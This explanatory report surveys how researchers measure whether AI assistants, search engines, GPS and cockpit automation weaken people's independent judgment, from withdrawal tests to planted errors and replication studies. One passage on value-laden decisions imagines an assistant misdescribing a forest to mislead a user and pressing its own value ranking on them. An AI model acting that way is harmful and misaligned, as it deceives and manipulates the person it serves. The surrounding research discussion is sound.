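# Measuring whether AI assistants erode users' independent judgment over months of use

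## What would count as erosion of independent judgment?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, draft text, write code and give advice. Many people use one every day, and researchers in psychology, education and medicine want to know how months of such use affect independent judgment. Independent judgment here means the ability and readiness to reach and check a conclusion without the assistant. That ability might weaken, never develop, or stay the same.

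Assisted performance is the quality of a person's work while the assistant is available. Unassisted performance is how well the same person does on new, comparable tasks without it. Assisted performance is easy to observe because companies keep interaction logs, which record what users typed and how the assistant replied. Unassisted performance is harder to observe because it requires a withdrawal test, in which researchers remove the assistant after a period of use and set new tasks. Most withdrawal tests so far have used mathematics, coding or reading exercises. Few have tested judgment, such as weighing conflicting evidence or noticing that a confidently stated answer is wrong.

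Heavy use of an assistant does not in itself count as erosion of independent judgment. People have always used external aids to reduce the mental work of a task, which is called cognitive offloading, and reliance on an assistant (acting on its output) can be sensible.

### Four outcomes that look alike in a log

Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant for every budget analysis she needs. Her usage log would look much the same whether she had forgotten how to do the analysis, had never learned, could do it but gave up as soon as it got difficult, or had decided her time was better spent elsewhere.

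Deskilling is the loss of an ability a person already had. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes it as atrophy through disuse. Each act of delegation may be reasonable and even efficient, but together they wear away the skill. The paper ranks deskilling as the most visible of the harms it discusses, because learners do worse on assessments that used to show their competence. However, the decline is visible only if someone keeps giving those assessments without the assistant. An employer who looks only at assisted work would not see it.

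Never learning a skill is different from losing one, and Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, calls it never-skilling. A news article in JMIR, a digital-medicine journal, reports a proposal that this could happen to medical students in three ways: the assistant supplies the answers, so clinical reasoning never develops; the student never learns when to trust an output and when to verify it; or the student's monitoring of their own thinking stays weak. Only the first concerns a skill in the ordinary sense; the others are close to judgment. Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling because a novice's scores start low and stay low, so the harm is visible only in comparison with similar people who learned without the assistant. Greengrass adds a variant called mis-skilling, in which the user absorbs the assistant's errors and carries them into later reasoning.

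A person can also keep the ability but lose the willingness to use it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Participants solved fraction problems online, some with an AI assistant, and then everyone worked alone on three final problems, which they could skip. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers interpreted a skip as a decision not to try. In the first experiment, which analyzed 305 people, those who had used the assistant skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the others. In a second experiment, with 585 people and better controls, the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers skipped more often (13%), but they had chosen to use it that way and may have differed from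 the rest to begin with.

Liu and colleagues regard skipping as independent of ability. That seems too strong, since people have more reason to skip problems they find hard. Still, their results show how easily a single test score can mix the two. In the first experiment, the assistant group solved 57% of the final problems and the control group 74%, a gap that the screening of participants may have inflated. Skipped problems account for 9 of those 17 points and wrong answers for the other 8. A researcher who reported only the share solved would attribute the whole gap to a loss of ability. These results concern fraction arithmetic after a session of about 15 minutes, so they can't establish whether people also stop trying to form their own opinions.

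Some users delegate by choice, such as a manager who could do an analysis but would rather not. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its model Claude, counts reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone asks for a piece of code and has no wish to learn to write it. On a withdrawal test, the manager would do as well as before, at least for a while. But she is no longer practising the skill, and if the account of atrophy in *AI as Teammate* is right, that disuse can turn into deskilling without any further decision on her part. A single test cannot show how far a person has moved from delegation to deskilling.

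### Performance and learning

Educational psychologists faced a version of this measurement problem long before AI. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define learning as lasting changes in knowledge or skill that survive a long gap and transfer to new situations. They define performance as the temporary fluctuations an observer can see during or right after practice. Their review collects evidence that each can change without the other.

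In the classic case of hidden learning, Tolman and Honzik (1930) put three groups of rats into a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and a third found food only from day 11 onward. Until then, the third group made as many errors as the group that never found food. Once food appeared, its errors dropped at once to about the level of the group that always found food, so the rats had already learned the maze. Human training gives similar results. In a 1969 study by Stelmach, people who practised climbing a ladder with little rest climbed fewer rungs during training than a well-rested group, but caught up with it on a later test.

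The reverse also happens. Practising one thing in a single block usually raises scores during the session, but spreading the practice over time usually produces more lasting learning. Learners tend to mistake smooth performance in practice for lasting learning, and may come to prefer the less effective method. Soderstrom and Bjork drew their evidence from motor skills and verbal memory, so applying it to judgment is an inference.

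It is fairly safe to infer that work done with an assistant is performance under unusually favorable conditions, and that a high standard of assisted work is compatible with learning, stagnation or decline. A test given immediately after the assistant is withdrawn also measures performance, including the effects of any confusion or annoyance at the change. Liu and colleagues set their three final fraction problems directly after the assisted ones, so they measured immediate unassisted performance. Confirming a lasting loss would require a later test.

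### Who did the thinking

Two people can use the same assistant, hand in the same essay and come away with different abilities. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) offers quantities for describing how this happens.

The assigned interface is the form in which the system delivers help. It may give answers, offer hints, comment on the user's attempt or evaluate that attempt. Fan keeps this apart from who actually does the thinking, because one student can click passively through hints while another picks apart a finished answer line by line. The division of labor has several parts (planning, generating, monitoring, verifying, correcting), and a person can hand over some of them and keep others. Somebody who lets the assistant draft a report and then checks every figure has delegated the generating and kept the verifying. The immediate output is the essay, program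 or answer that results. Finally there is the change in unassisted capability:

*change in unassisted capability = what the person can do alone afterwards − what the person could do alone at the start*

Fan includes retention over time and transfer to new problems in that capability, so a good score on yesterday's exercise would not be enough.

Disagreements about AI and skill often come from comparing different items on this list. Company logs record the output and give rough clues to who did the thinking, but they don't measure what the user can do alone. Experiments can measure that, and they can assign the interface at random to test its causal effect. They have not yet randomly assigned how the thinking is divided between the user and the AI. In the evidence Fan reviewed, three studies randomized the interface and none randomized this division. The popular explanation that people keep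 their skills if they keep doing the thinking is plausible and consistent with much of the data, but nobody has established it, because stronger or more motivated learners may be the ones who choose to think.

Fan also separates people who already have an ability in some field from people who are still developing it. The distinction applies field by field, so an experienced programmer learning an unfamiliar library counts as a beginner there. Researchers have studied deskilling mostly through logs of skilled work and never-skilling mostly through experiments on students. To address this split, Fan proposes linking consenting users' logs to independent tests. The studies behind the framework mainly concern academic and technical skills.

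### Two contrasts and an invented example

The change in unassisted capability compares people with their own past. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, compares them with other people who spent the time differently. The task in question is verification, deciding whether a claim one meets online is true, which is nearer to judgment than arithmetic is. Trattner defines two quantities as averages over groups. In simplified form, the Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) is

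*ETE = later unassisted accuracy after practice with AI − later unassisted accuracy after a comparison activity*

and the Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) is

*TRC = accuracy now with the tool − accuracy now without the tool*

The ETE requires a delay, claims that participants have not seen before, and the same resources for both groups during the test, including web search if either group has it. The comparison group can practice without AI or do an unrelated task. The TRC requires no delay, but the researcher must randomize whether the tool is available among people with the same history of practice.

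An invented example shows how the quantities differ. A group of users, working alone, judges an average of 70% of test claims correctly at the start. After six months of daily use, the group averages 90% with the assistant and 70% without it. A comparison group also starts at 70%, practises for the same six months without AI, and reaches 78%. The example uses group averages because Trattner's quantities do not apply to one individual.

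| Invented figures | Alone at the start | With the assistant after six months | Alone after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised with the assistant | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Practised without AI | 70% | not tested | 78% |

The Tool-Removal Cost is 90 − 70 = 20 points. The change from baseline is 70 − 70 = 0, so there has been no deskilling, which would have required a fall below 70%. The Epistemic Transfer Effect against unassisted practice is 70 − 78 = −8 points. The assistant users are 8 points below where six months of ordinary practice would have put them, which makes this a mild case of never-skilling, one of the four outcomes.

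A researcher who measured only the user would miss this. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose to track unassisted performance through periodic "AI-off" tests and divide the change by the time elapsed. They count any result of zero or above as preserved capability, so the invented user, at zero points a month, would pass. They tested their measures only in a computer simulation with no human participants, but the design itself has a weakness. Without a comparison group, it can't distinguish a user who would have improved without the assistant from one who would have stayed the same anyway.

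The choice of comparison group matters just as much. If a third invented group spent the six months on something unrelated and finished at 65%, the assistant users would be 5 points ahead of it. This comparison and the one with unassisted practice are both accurate, and Trattner, who makes the same point with different invented figures, recommends reporting them separately. The comparison with unassisted practice suits a training program choosing between methods, but the comparison with the third group is more realistic for someone who would otherwise never have practised at all.

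The 20-point removal cost is the easiest figure to misread. Trattner warns that, despite its name, it measures neither dependence nor lost skill. If the company releases a better model and the user's assisted score rises to 95%, the removal cost grows to 25 points even though nothing about the user has changed. As assistants improve, removal costs will tend to grow even among people whose own abilities are stable.

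Clean measurements of this kind are also hard to get. In a study that Trattner describes, 552 American adults practised judging health claims under one of three arrangements, two of which used AI. In one of the AI groups, accuracy in a test straight after practice was 88.6% with the assistant and 69.2% without. Everyone had the assistant for the first four claims and lost it for the last four, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later scores. Trattner therefore declines to interpret the 19.4-point gap as the effect of removing the assistant.

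### Why judgment is harder to score than arithmetic

The fraction problem 5/6 − 1/3 has one answer, and a computer can mark it. People's judgments of claims about health or politics can be marked almost as clearly if experts first agree on a verdict for each claim. But some claims are mixed or uncertain, experts disagree about others, and marking an answer right or wrong doesn't record how sure the person was. Trattner suggests also asking for a probability. The Brier score, a standard measure, takes the person's stated probability of being right, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. Lower scores are better. A person who was 90% sure and wrong gets 0.81, while one who was 55% sure and wrong gets about 0.30. Two people with the same accuracy can get very different scores, and the one who is less sure of the answers that are more likely to be wrong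 has better judgment.

Sometimes the right response is not to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) treats deciding whether one knows enough to answer as a part of judgment that earlier studies of accuracy left out. The experiment gave people access to systematically unreliable AI answers and tested whether they still declined to answer when unsure. They declined less often, even though they earned money for accuracy. The advice was deliberately bad. Deferring to good advice is sensible, so a study that uses good advice can't easily distinguish weakened judgment from common sense.

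The same difficulty is worse when measuring whether users spot errors, because an assistant that is always right gives them none to catch. Liu and colleagues gave their assistant the correct solution to every fraction problem, so their experiments could not show whether participants would have noticed a wrong one. To test for overreliance, which means accepting the assistant's output when it is wrong, researchers need to plant errors in places they know.

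A correct conclusion may also not be the person's own. *Althea* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, adopts the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea that responsible judgment requires people to be the source of their own conclusions. A system that gives people a verified verdict replaces that activity, even when the verdict is accurate. Marking the final answer cannot reveal the difference, but a later test on new claims can reveal part of it by showing whether the person can do the work alone.

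Decisions that depend on values have no answer key. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes human judgments as dependent on personal values, cultural norms and what is at stake for the person who decides. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversation logs, gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead that person about the facts, for instance by describing a forest with endangered species as degraded scrubland, and a researcher could check this. It could also press the person into ranking economic need above the environment, or the reverse. Neither ranking is an error, but the problem is that it would no longer be the person's own. To detect that, a researcher would need to know what the person valued beforehand.

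Fan lists three possible substitutes: how people choose a problem when the brief is vague, how often they start checking something without being prompted, and how stable their commitments are under counter-argument. Each is a proxy, something easy to observe that stands in for the ability we want to measure, and Fan presents them as hypotheses that still need validation. For example, a person who never yields to counter-argument may be firm or stubborn, and good judgment sometimes requires changing one's mind.

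### When a lost skill matters

Deskilling is the loss of an ability, and whether it is a harm depends on what the ability was for. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In their view, that person has lost a skill but still has as much power over their own life. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what they value, or to act on what they value. They treat deference similarly. Children defer to parents and adults sometimes hand over authority willingly, and whether this is harmful depends on what follows.

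Trattner reaches a similar position by considering measurement, noting that a calculator can be valuable without teaching arithmetic. Retained ability matters most when people use the tool repeatedly, the task involves strategies they can learn, they are likely to face similar situations without equivalent help, and mistakes have real consequences. Most people are unlikely to have to navigate by the stars, so that ability fails the third condition, but a doctor's ability to recognize an urgent case during a computer outage meets all four.

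The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah (2025) points out in *The Age of De-Skilling* that human capability has always been spread across networks of people, citing the old example that no one person knows how to make a pencil, because it takes foresters, miners, chemists and others. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) likewise observes that earlier tools for memory and calculation often led people to reorganize and specialize their mental work, without a general decline. On this view, a drop in some unassisted score may be no more alarming than a chemist not knowing forestry.

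The argument is persuasive for particular skills but weaker for judgment. A person who hands over navigation still has to decide where to go. *AI as Part of Self* itself places the danger where AI systems take over evaluative and normative functions and people develop no new practices to replace them. In medicine, Greengrass similarly distinguishes offloading a piece of reasoning, such as recalling or ranking possible diagnoses, from judging whether the output is accurate, well supported and applicable to the patient. The doctor still has to make that judgment, because nobody else in the room is checking the output.

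For factual questions, defenders of delegation may be right that a sufficiently reliable assistant would need as little checking as GPS, depending on its error rate. That argument does not apply to the forest example, where no error rate exists. Delegation also poses a problem for the standard that Askell and colleagues propose, which asks whether a person would, on reflection, endorse their reliance. This works well for someone who wants a piece of code, but someone who has handed over judgment generally would have to reflect using the ability that is in doubt.

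## What did research on search engines, GPS and calculators find?

People used calculators, search engines and GPS for mental work long before AI assistants existed, and researchers developed several ways to measure the effects. Most of their studies tested memory, arithmetic or navigation rather than judgment. Studies of whether people know the limits of their own knowledge come closer to testing judgment.

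### Why people offload

*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) counts both tilting your head to look at a rotated image and setting a phone reminder for an appointment as offloading. It explains offloading mainly through metacognition, meaning people's beliefs about their own thinking. People use an aid when they believe it will work better than their unaided mind, and those beliefs are often inaccurate.

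In experiments with rotated words, how often participants physically turned to read the words closely matched how much they thought turning would help, but not how much it actually helped. Frequent use of an aid can therefore reflect a lack of confidence as much as a lack of ability.

Taking the aid away can itself discourage people. In an experiment on remembering letters, removing the option to offload lowered participants' estimates of their own memory and made them less motivated to report the letters correctly. Similar discouragement may explain some of the skipped fraction problems in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

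### Four experiments on the "Google effect"

In 2011, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner published four experiments in *Science* under the title *Google Effects on Memory*. Their best-known finding, usually called the Google effect, is that people remember less of what they expect to be able to look up later.

The first experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers, not whether people remember facts. Participants answered a block of easy or hard trivia questions, then saw words in red or blue and pressed a key to name each color, while holding a six-digit number in mind. People take longer to name a word's color when the word is already on their mind, because its meaning distracts them. After hard questions, participants took an average of 712 milliseconds to name the color of computer words such as "modem" and 591 milliseconds for general words such as "piano". The gap was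 smaller after easy questions. At best, this task measures which ideas come to mind, not whether people would search or whether they could find the answer without searching.

In the second experiment, participants read 40 trivia statements, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, and typed them into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase it. Everyone then wrote down as many statements as they could remember. Those who expected the computer to erase the statements recalled 31%, compared with 22% for those who expected it to save them. Among participants explicitly asked to memorize the statements, the figures were 29% and 19%, so the instruction made little difference.

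The third experiment tested recognition, which is easier than recall. Participants saw the statements again, half of them with a changed name or date, and judged whether each was exactly what they had read. They correctly judged 93% of the statements they believed had been erased and 85% to 88% of those they believed had been saved. But they were better at remembering that the computer had saved a statement than that it had erased one.

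The fourth experiment is the source of the popular claim that people now remember where information is stored instead of the information itself. Participants recalled 49% of the folders where the computer had saved their statements, but only 23% of the statements. The comparison was uneven, as Sparrow and her coauthors acknowledged. Each question about a folder included a word from the statement ("What folder was the statement about the ostrich saved in?"), while participants had to recall the statements without a cue.

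When the paper appeared, the British Psychological Society pointed out that none of the four experiments involved the internet. It added that people might forget trivia just as readily after writing it in a notebook or telling it to a friend. The experiments also provide no evidence about deskilling, because forgetting a fact about an ostrich doesn't mean that a participant had become worse at remembering things in general.

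### What happened when others repeated them

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 21 prominent experiments, most of them with much larger samples than the originals, in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018). Eight did not replicate, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). One of the eight was the color-naming experiment. Its effect size, expressed as a correlation where 0 means no effect, fell from 0.37 among 69 participants in the original to 0.05 among 234 in the replication.

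The original team had not answered requests for materials, so the replicators had to program the task from the published description. The original team later identified several differences, including that they had given participants a new six-digit number before every word, while the replicators gave one number for a whole block. Camerer and colleagues think it implausible that this explains the failure, but they can't rule it out.

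Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, repeated the experiment with these objections in mind. Participants got a new number before each word and saw each word only once, and the computer words were up to date ("WhatsApp", "hotspot"). Hesselmann tested 117 people and analyzed the 89 who were 44 or younger, because the original participants were students.

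| Average time to name the color (milliseconds) | General words, easy questions | Computer words, easy questions | General words, hard questions | Computer words, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow, Liu and Wegner | 559 | 603 | 591 | 712 |
| Hesselmann | 830 | 901 | 825 | 821 |

The prediction is that computer words slow people down more after hard questions than after easy ones. In the original data, the extra delay was (712 − 591) − (603 − 559) = 77 milliseconds. In Hesselmann's data, it was (821 − 825) − (901 − 830) = −75 milliseconds, opposite to the prediction but statistically indistinguishable from zero. These data were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

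Hesselmann also asked participants what they normally do when they face a hard general-knowledge question. Of the 78 who answered, 73% said they look it up online. The color-naming task was supposed to reveal this habit but did not, which is a good reason to stop using it as a measure of dependence on anything.

Camerer and colleagues retested only the first significant experiment in each paper, so their results don't cover the memory experiments. Other researchers have repeated those, with mixed results. According to the Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, scholars at an annual meeting of the Association for Psychological Science described repeated failures to find that people remember erased statements better than saved ones.

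Later researchers reproduced the effect after changing the design. In experiments published in 2021, participants first went through a practice phase in which saving either worked or proved unreliable. Afterward, only those who had seen saving work remembered saved statements less well than erased ones. The effect appeared again in a second experiment that covered ten trivia topics. One would expect the practice phase to matter if people decide how much effort to put into memorizing, since anyone who doubts that a file will still be there has a reason to learn its contents.

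Work on other tasks suggests the same. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl and colleagues (2021) had people copy patterns on a screen and let them look back at the original instead of holding it in mind. Offloading made copying faster but weakened people's memory of the patterns if they did not know a memory test was coming. When they did know, the results were more mixed. It seems that people who offload mostly store less of the material, and that they can partly make up for this when they have a reason to.

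Remembering less of one thing can also free up memory for another. The Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information* describes experiments by Storm and Stone (2015) in which students studied two files in turn and remembered the second better if they had saved the first. The benefit disappeared when the researchers told students that the saved file might not be accessible later. A study that tested only memory for the saved file would have found a decline without detecting this benefit.

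Writers on AI have simplified these findings in opposite directions. *Outsourcing cognition* (2025), an article on the psychological costs of AI, presents the Google effect as established. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) say that components of the recall finding have repeatedly failed to replicate, citing Camerer and colleagues as part of their evidence, although that team tested only color naming. The evidence supports a position between the two, that people remember less of what they have stored elsewhere if they trust the store.

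### Searching again when the questions get easier

Storm, Stone and Benjamin (2017) measured people's choices rather than their memory. UC Santa Cruz's *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are to keep Googling* (2016) describes the design. One group answered trivia questions from memory, and another had to use the internet. Everyone then received a slightly easier set and could choose whether to use Google. Those who had searched the first time were more likely to search for these answers than those who had relied on memory.

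According to the publisher's press release, Cision's *How the Internet is increasingly taking over human memory*, these participants also spent less time consulting their own memory before they searched. Thirty percent of those who had used the internet for the first set did not try to answer even one of the simple questions from memory.

The effect persisted in a version where participants had to get off a sofa and use an old, slow iPod touch to reach the search engine, so convenience does not fully explain it. The researchers also decided who would start by searching, so the effect can't just be habitual searchers continuing to search.

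The Google experiment is the closest precedent for a behavioral measure of dependence on an AI assistant. It recorded whether people tried to answer questions themselves while Google was available, using questions easy enough to be worth trying. Liu and colleagues took the assistant away, so participants could only work on a problem or give up. Daily life is more like the Google experiment, because an assistant is nearly always available and the user decides each time whether to think first.

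However, the experiment did not measure whether the participants who never tried to answer from memory could have done so. They might have answered most of the easy questions correctly without Google. Searching for something one half knows can also be sensible when a search takes a few seconds and a mistake would matter. Storm and Stone, discussing the same work with a colleague, note that people often avoid the internet when it would probably help them. People who start searching more could therefore be correcting earlier underuse. The experiment also covered only one session, so it can't show whether the tendency to search fades overnight or builds up over months.

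Researchers could adapt the measure to assistants by first testing which questions a person can answer alone. Months later, they would give the person similar questions with the assistant available, record how often the person tries to answer before asking it, and then give more questions without it. If attempts fell but unassisted scores held steady, the person would have lost some readiness to think independently but not the ability. If both fell, the person would have lost some of the ability too. The same approach could work for judgment if researchers used questions such as which of two conflicting news reports is better supported.

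An interaction log alone would not be enough for this, because it would leave out every question the person answered without asking.

### Feeling knowledgeable after a search

Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) tested whether searching the internet distorts people's sense of what they know without it. They had some participants search for answers to questions such as why golf balls have dimples, and later asked all participants to rate their own knowledge. Those who had searched rated their knowledge higher than those who had not. The sample was 119 men and 83 women recruited online, according to the British Psychological Society.

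PsyPost's *Searching the internet inflates estimates of internal knowledge* reports that the inflation shrank or disappeared when the researchers gave participants a link to the source, so that they did not have to search for it, and when the self-assessment was about participants' own lives, where the internet would be of little use. The researchers concluded that the act of searching inflates people's ratings of their own knowledge, and only for topics on which the internet could plausibly help.

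PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* describes an experiment by Ward (2021) in which participants answered easy, medium or hard questions with or without Google. On the medium questions, Google users thought they were smarter, rated their memory as better, and expected to know more in the future. Google made no difference to these judgments on easy questions, and on hard ones it raised only how much participants expected to know in the future. The researchers' explanation, reported by the British Psychological Society, is that people can tell fairly well whether they know the answer to an easy or a hard question but are less certain about those in between.

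A self-rating becomes more informative when a test follows it:

*overestimate = predicted unassisted score − actual unassisted score*

KQED's *Recent studies on the Google effect add to evidence* describes five later experiments that compared people's confidence with their results. By this measure, someone who expects to get 8 out of 10 alone and gets 5 has overestimated by 3. Participants who searched the internet for material scored lower on a quiz than those who did not search, yet they were at least as confident that they had mastered the material.

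How much people overrate their own knowledge is the closest measure of judgment in this older literature, because people who overrate what they know have less reason to check it. But the quizzes tested knowledge of facts. Someone can be overconfident about trivia and careful about a medical decision, so a study of judgment would need to ask people for predictions about the decisions it covers.

### GPS and calculators

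Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) came closer to studying long-term use than the search-engine researchers did. They recorded how much 50 regular drivers had relied on GPS and tested their spatial memory in virtual environments, without GPS. According to Margondai and colleagues, habitual users had worse spatial memory that depends on the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in learning the layout of a place. Heavier use was also associated with a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years.

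That three-year result comes from only the 13 people Dahmani and Bohbot retested. In a group so small, one or two unusual cases can create a trend or hide one. The researchers also did not assign anyone to use GPS, so people whose spatial memory was already failing may have turned to it more. Dahmani and Bohbot doubt this explanation because heavier users did not report a poorer sense of direction. That is some evidence, but Fisher's and Ward's experiments show that people are not always good judges of their own abilities. The design is worth copying on a larger scale because it combines a baseline, years of ordinary use and a later test without the tool.

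There is much more evidence on calculators, and it is more reassuring. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies and Ellington (2003) combined 54, nearly all of them from classrooms. Margondai and colleagues cite both as showing that calculators improved students' operational skills (carrying out calculations) and problem-solving.

The details make the comparison with AI less reassuring. Ellington found the clear improvements when students had calculators in both lessons and tests, so those gains partly reflect the calculator's help during the test. When the tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, though she found no harm to students' skills. Hembree and Dessart did report gains on paper-and-pencil work, except in fourth grade (around age nine or ten), where sustained calculator use appeared to hold back the basic skills of average students. That looks more like never-skilling,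 where people don't develop a skill in the first place, than deskilling, where they lose one they had.

Hembree and Dessart described calculators used alongside traditional instruction, so students kept practicing arithmetic by hand. An adult who uses an AI assistant at work usually has no curriculum that requires practice without it. The calculator studies are good evidence that a powerful aid need not damage the skill it replaces, but they do not show what happens when people also stop practicing that skill because of the aid.

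A meta-analysis by Benge and Scullin (2025), cited by Margondai and colleagues, covered 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults. It found that those who used digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is evidence against the idea that technology use in general harms cognition, but the association may also arise because people in good cognitive health find new devices easier to take up.

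### Which measures suit an assistant that reasons

Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might differ from earlier tools because it can put people's thoughts together for them, while calculators and search engines took over only calculation and storage. Someone who searches for the causes of a war still has to compare several pages and decide what to believe, whereas an assistant can return a finished explanation. Margondai and colleagues present this as a hypothesis with early and limited support, but it affects which older measures are worth keeping.

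Recall of stored material has little value as a measure of judgment. A person may forget an assistant's explanation and still be able to work it out again, or remember its verdict word for word and be unable to assess the next claim. Trattner therefore insists on new claims in a delayed test, because familiar ones may test only memory of an earlier correction. The manipulation in the saved-and-erased experiments is still useful. Researchers could have everyone practice with an assistant, with half told they will have it in a later session and half told they won't, and then test both groups without it on new problems. If those who expected to lose it did better, that would suggest that people learn less from an assistant partly because they expect to keep it.

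Memory researchers have also planted errors, a method well suited to studying AI assistants. In *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, participants stored information externally, and the researchers secretly inserted extra items. Participants rarely noticed, and they often came to remember the inserted items as genuine. In a follow-up, telling people about an earlier manipulation made them less likely to accept a new one, so a study that repeats planted errors over months would have to keep participants from learning to expect them. These participants could in principle have noticed the change because they had seen the original information, but a user who asks an assistant an unfamiliar question has no such memory to compare with the answer. Researchers studying assistants must therefore plant errors that the user could detect by reasoning or by consulting a source.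 Research on automated cockpits, which counts the failures that operators miss, must similarly use failures that operators could detect.

It is harder to say whether the inflated self-ratings will reappear with AI assistants. Fisher and his coauthors found little or no inflation when they supplied the link, which suggests that people need to take an active part in finding an answer before they feel they knew it. People who use an assistant write the question, as searchers do, but don't have to look through results. They may feel less ownership of the answer than searchers do, or more if they reached it through a long conversation. Either way, the measure is easy to reuse because it requires only a prediction and a test.

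The GPS and calculator studies provide a format for that test, in which people do a defined task without the tool. But a paper-and-pencil arithmetic test can specify which calculation to perform, and a calculator wouldn't have made that choice anyway. An assistant can choose the approach as well as carry it out, so a test of its effects has to include problems where the person must decide what to find out, which sources to trust and when to stop looking.

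## What did research on automated cockpits and clinics measure?

An autopilot or a diagnostic program takes over more of a task than a calculator does, but the person using it stays responsible for the result. Researchers in aviation and medicine have measured whether people in this position notice when the automation makes a mistake, and how well they can still do the task themselves after the automation has done it for months or years.

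Most research on automated cockpits and clinics measured attention or technical skill. A person can fail at one and not the other. For example, a pilot who could land by hand may not notice that the autopilot has stopped working. Some tests came close to measuring judgment, such as those of whether pilots can work out what to do after an instrument fails.

### Inserting failures on purpose

By the 1980s, psychologists suspected that flight crews checked automated systems less when those systems usually worked, a tendency called automation complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced the first experimental evidence of how it affects performance.

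Twenty-four people who were not pilots did three tasks at once on a computer that simulated parts of a cockpit. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the center of a window, and they ran pumps to keep fuel tanks at the right level. The third task was to watch gauges for engine temperature and pressure and respond when a pointer left its normal range. An automated system did this task and corrected most malfunctions itself, but participants had to step in when it missed one.

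The researchers decided in advance which malfunctions the automation would miss. Each 10-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For some participants the automation's reliability was constant, so that it caught 14 of the 16 in every block (87.5%) or 9 of the 16 in every block (56.25%). For others it alternated between those two levels from one block to the next. The main measure was:

*detection rate = automation failures the participant caught ÷ all automation failures*

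After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33% of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability caught about 82%. Average reliability was about 72% in both arrangements, so the gap can't be due to one of them containing more failures. The likely explanation is that people check less once a system has behaved the same way for a while, and that changes in its behavior keep them checking.

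In a second experiment, the participants' only task was to watch the gauges. They caught nearly all the failures, regardless of the automation's reliability.

The design needs the failures because careful and careless participants would otherwise end the session with identical records. It also needs the competing tasks, which people nearly always have in ordinary work. When there is nothing else to do, almost everyone checks, so the test can't identify who would stop checking under pressure.

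Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that a person with several tasks has to divide their attention, and that looking rarely at a reliable gauge may be the best way to do it. Even someone who divided their attention perfectly would miss some failures, so a low detection rate does not prove carelessness. To show that someone was at fault for being complacent, a researcher would need to know how often they looked and how often they should have looked, given how likely a failure was and how serious it would be.

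### Complacency and automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, distinguished two problems that earlier writers had often treated as one. Complacency is a monitoring problem in which a person supervising an automated process attends to something else and misses a malfunction. Automation bias is a decision problem in which a person uses an aid's alerts or advice instead of looking for other information.

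Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the aid gave no alert, as when a doctor overlooks a growth because the software did not mark it. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when a doctor removes healthy tissue because the software marked it. The term "overreliance", as used for AI assistants, mainly covers commission errors.

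Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that attention plays a central part in both complacency and automation bias, and that both affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Automation bias also appears in teams, so adding a second person to check does not reliably prevent it.

The gauge experiment measured vigilance, since the participants knew what a malfunction looked like and only had to see it. Automation bias is closer to judgment because the person has to weigh the aid's advice against other evidence. Neither measure shows that a person has lost an ability, because someone who misses a failure while the automation is running might do the same task well without it.

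### What pilots and accountants forgot

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why operators of automated systems still need the skills they stop practicing. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. Physical skills and knowledge fade without use, so the operator is out of practice when taking over, and handling a failure takes more skill than normal running. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant had learned the job by hand, but their successors would not have that experience.

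Bainbridge's paper makes an argument, based mainly on industrial plants, and doesn't measure skill loss. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested part of that argument in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varied how much automation the pilots could use, and graded the flying. They also interrupted the pilots to ask what they were thinking about.

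The pilots' hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, were somewhat rusty but still adequate, even though many said they seldom practiced. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Trattner, citing the study, likewise identifies navigation and recalling procedures as the skills that degraded.

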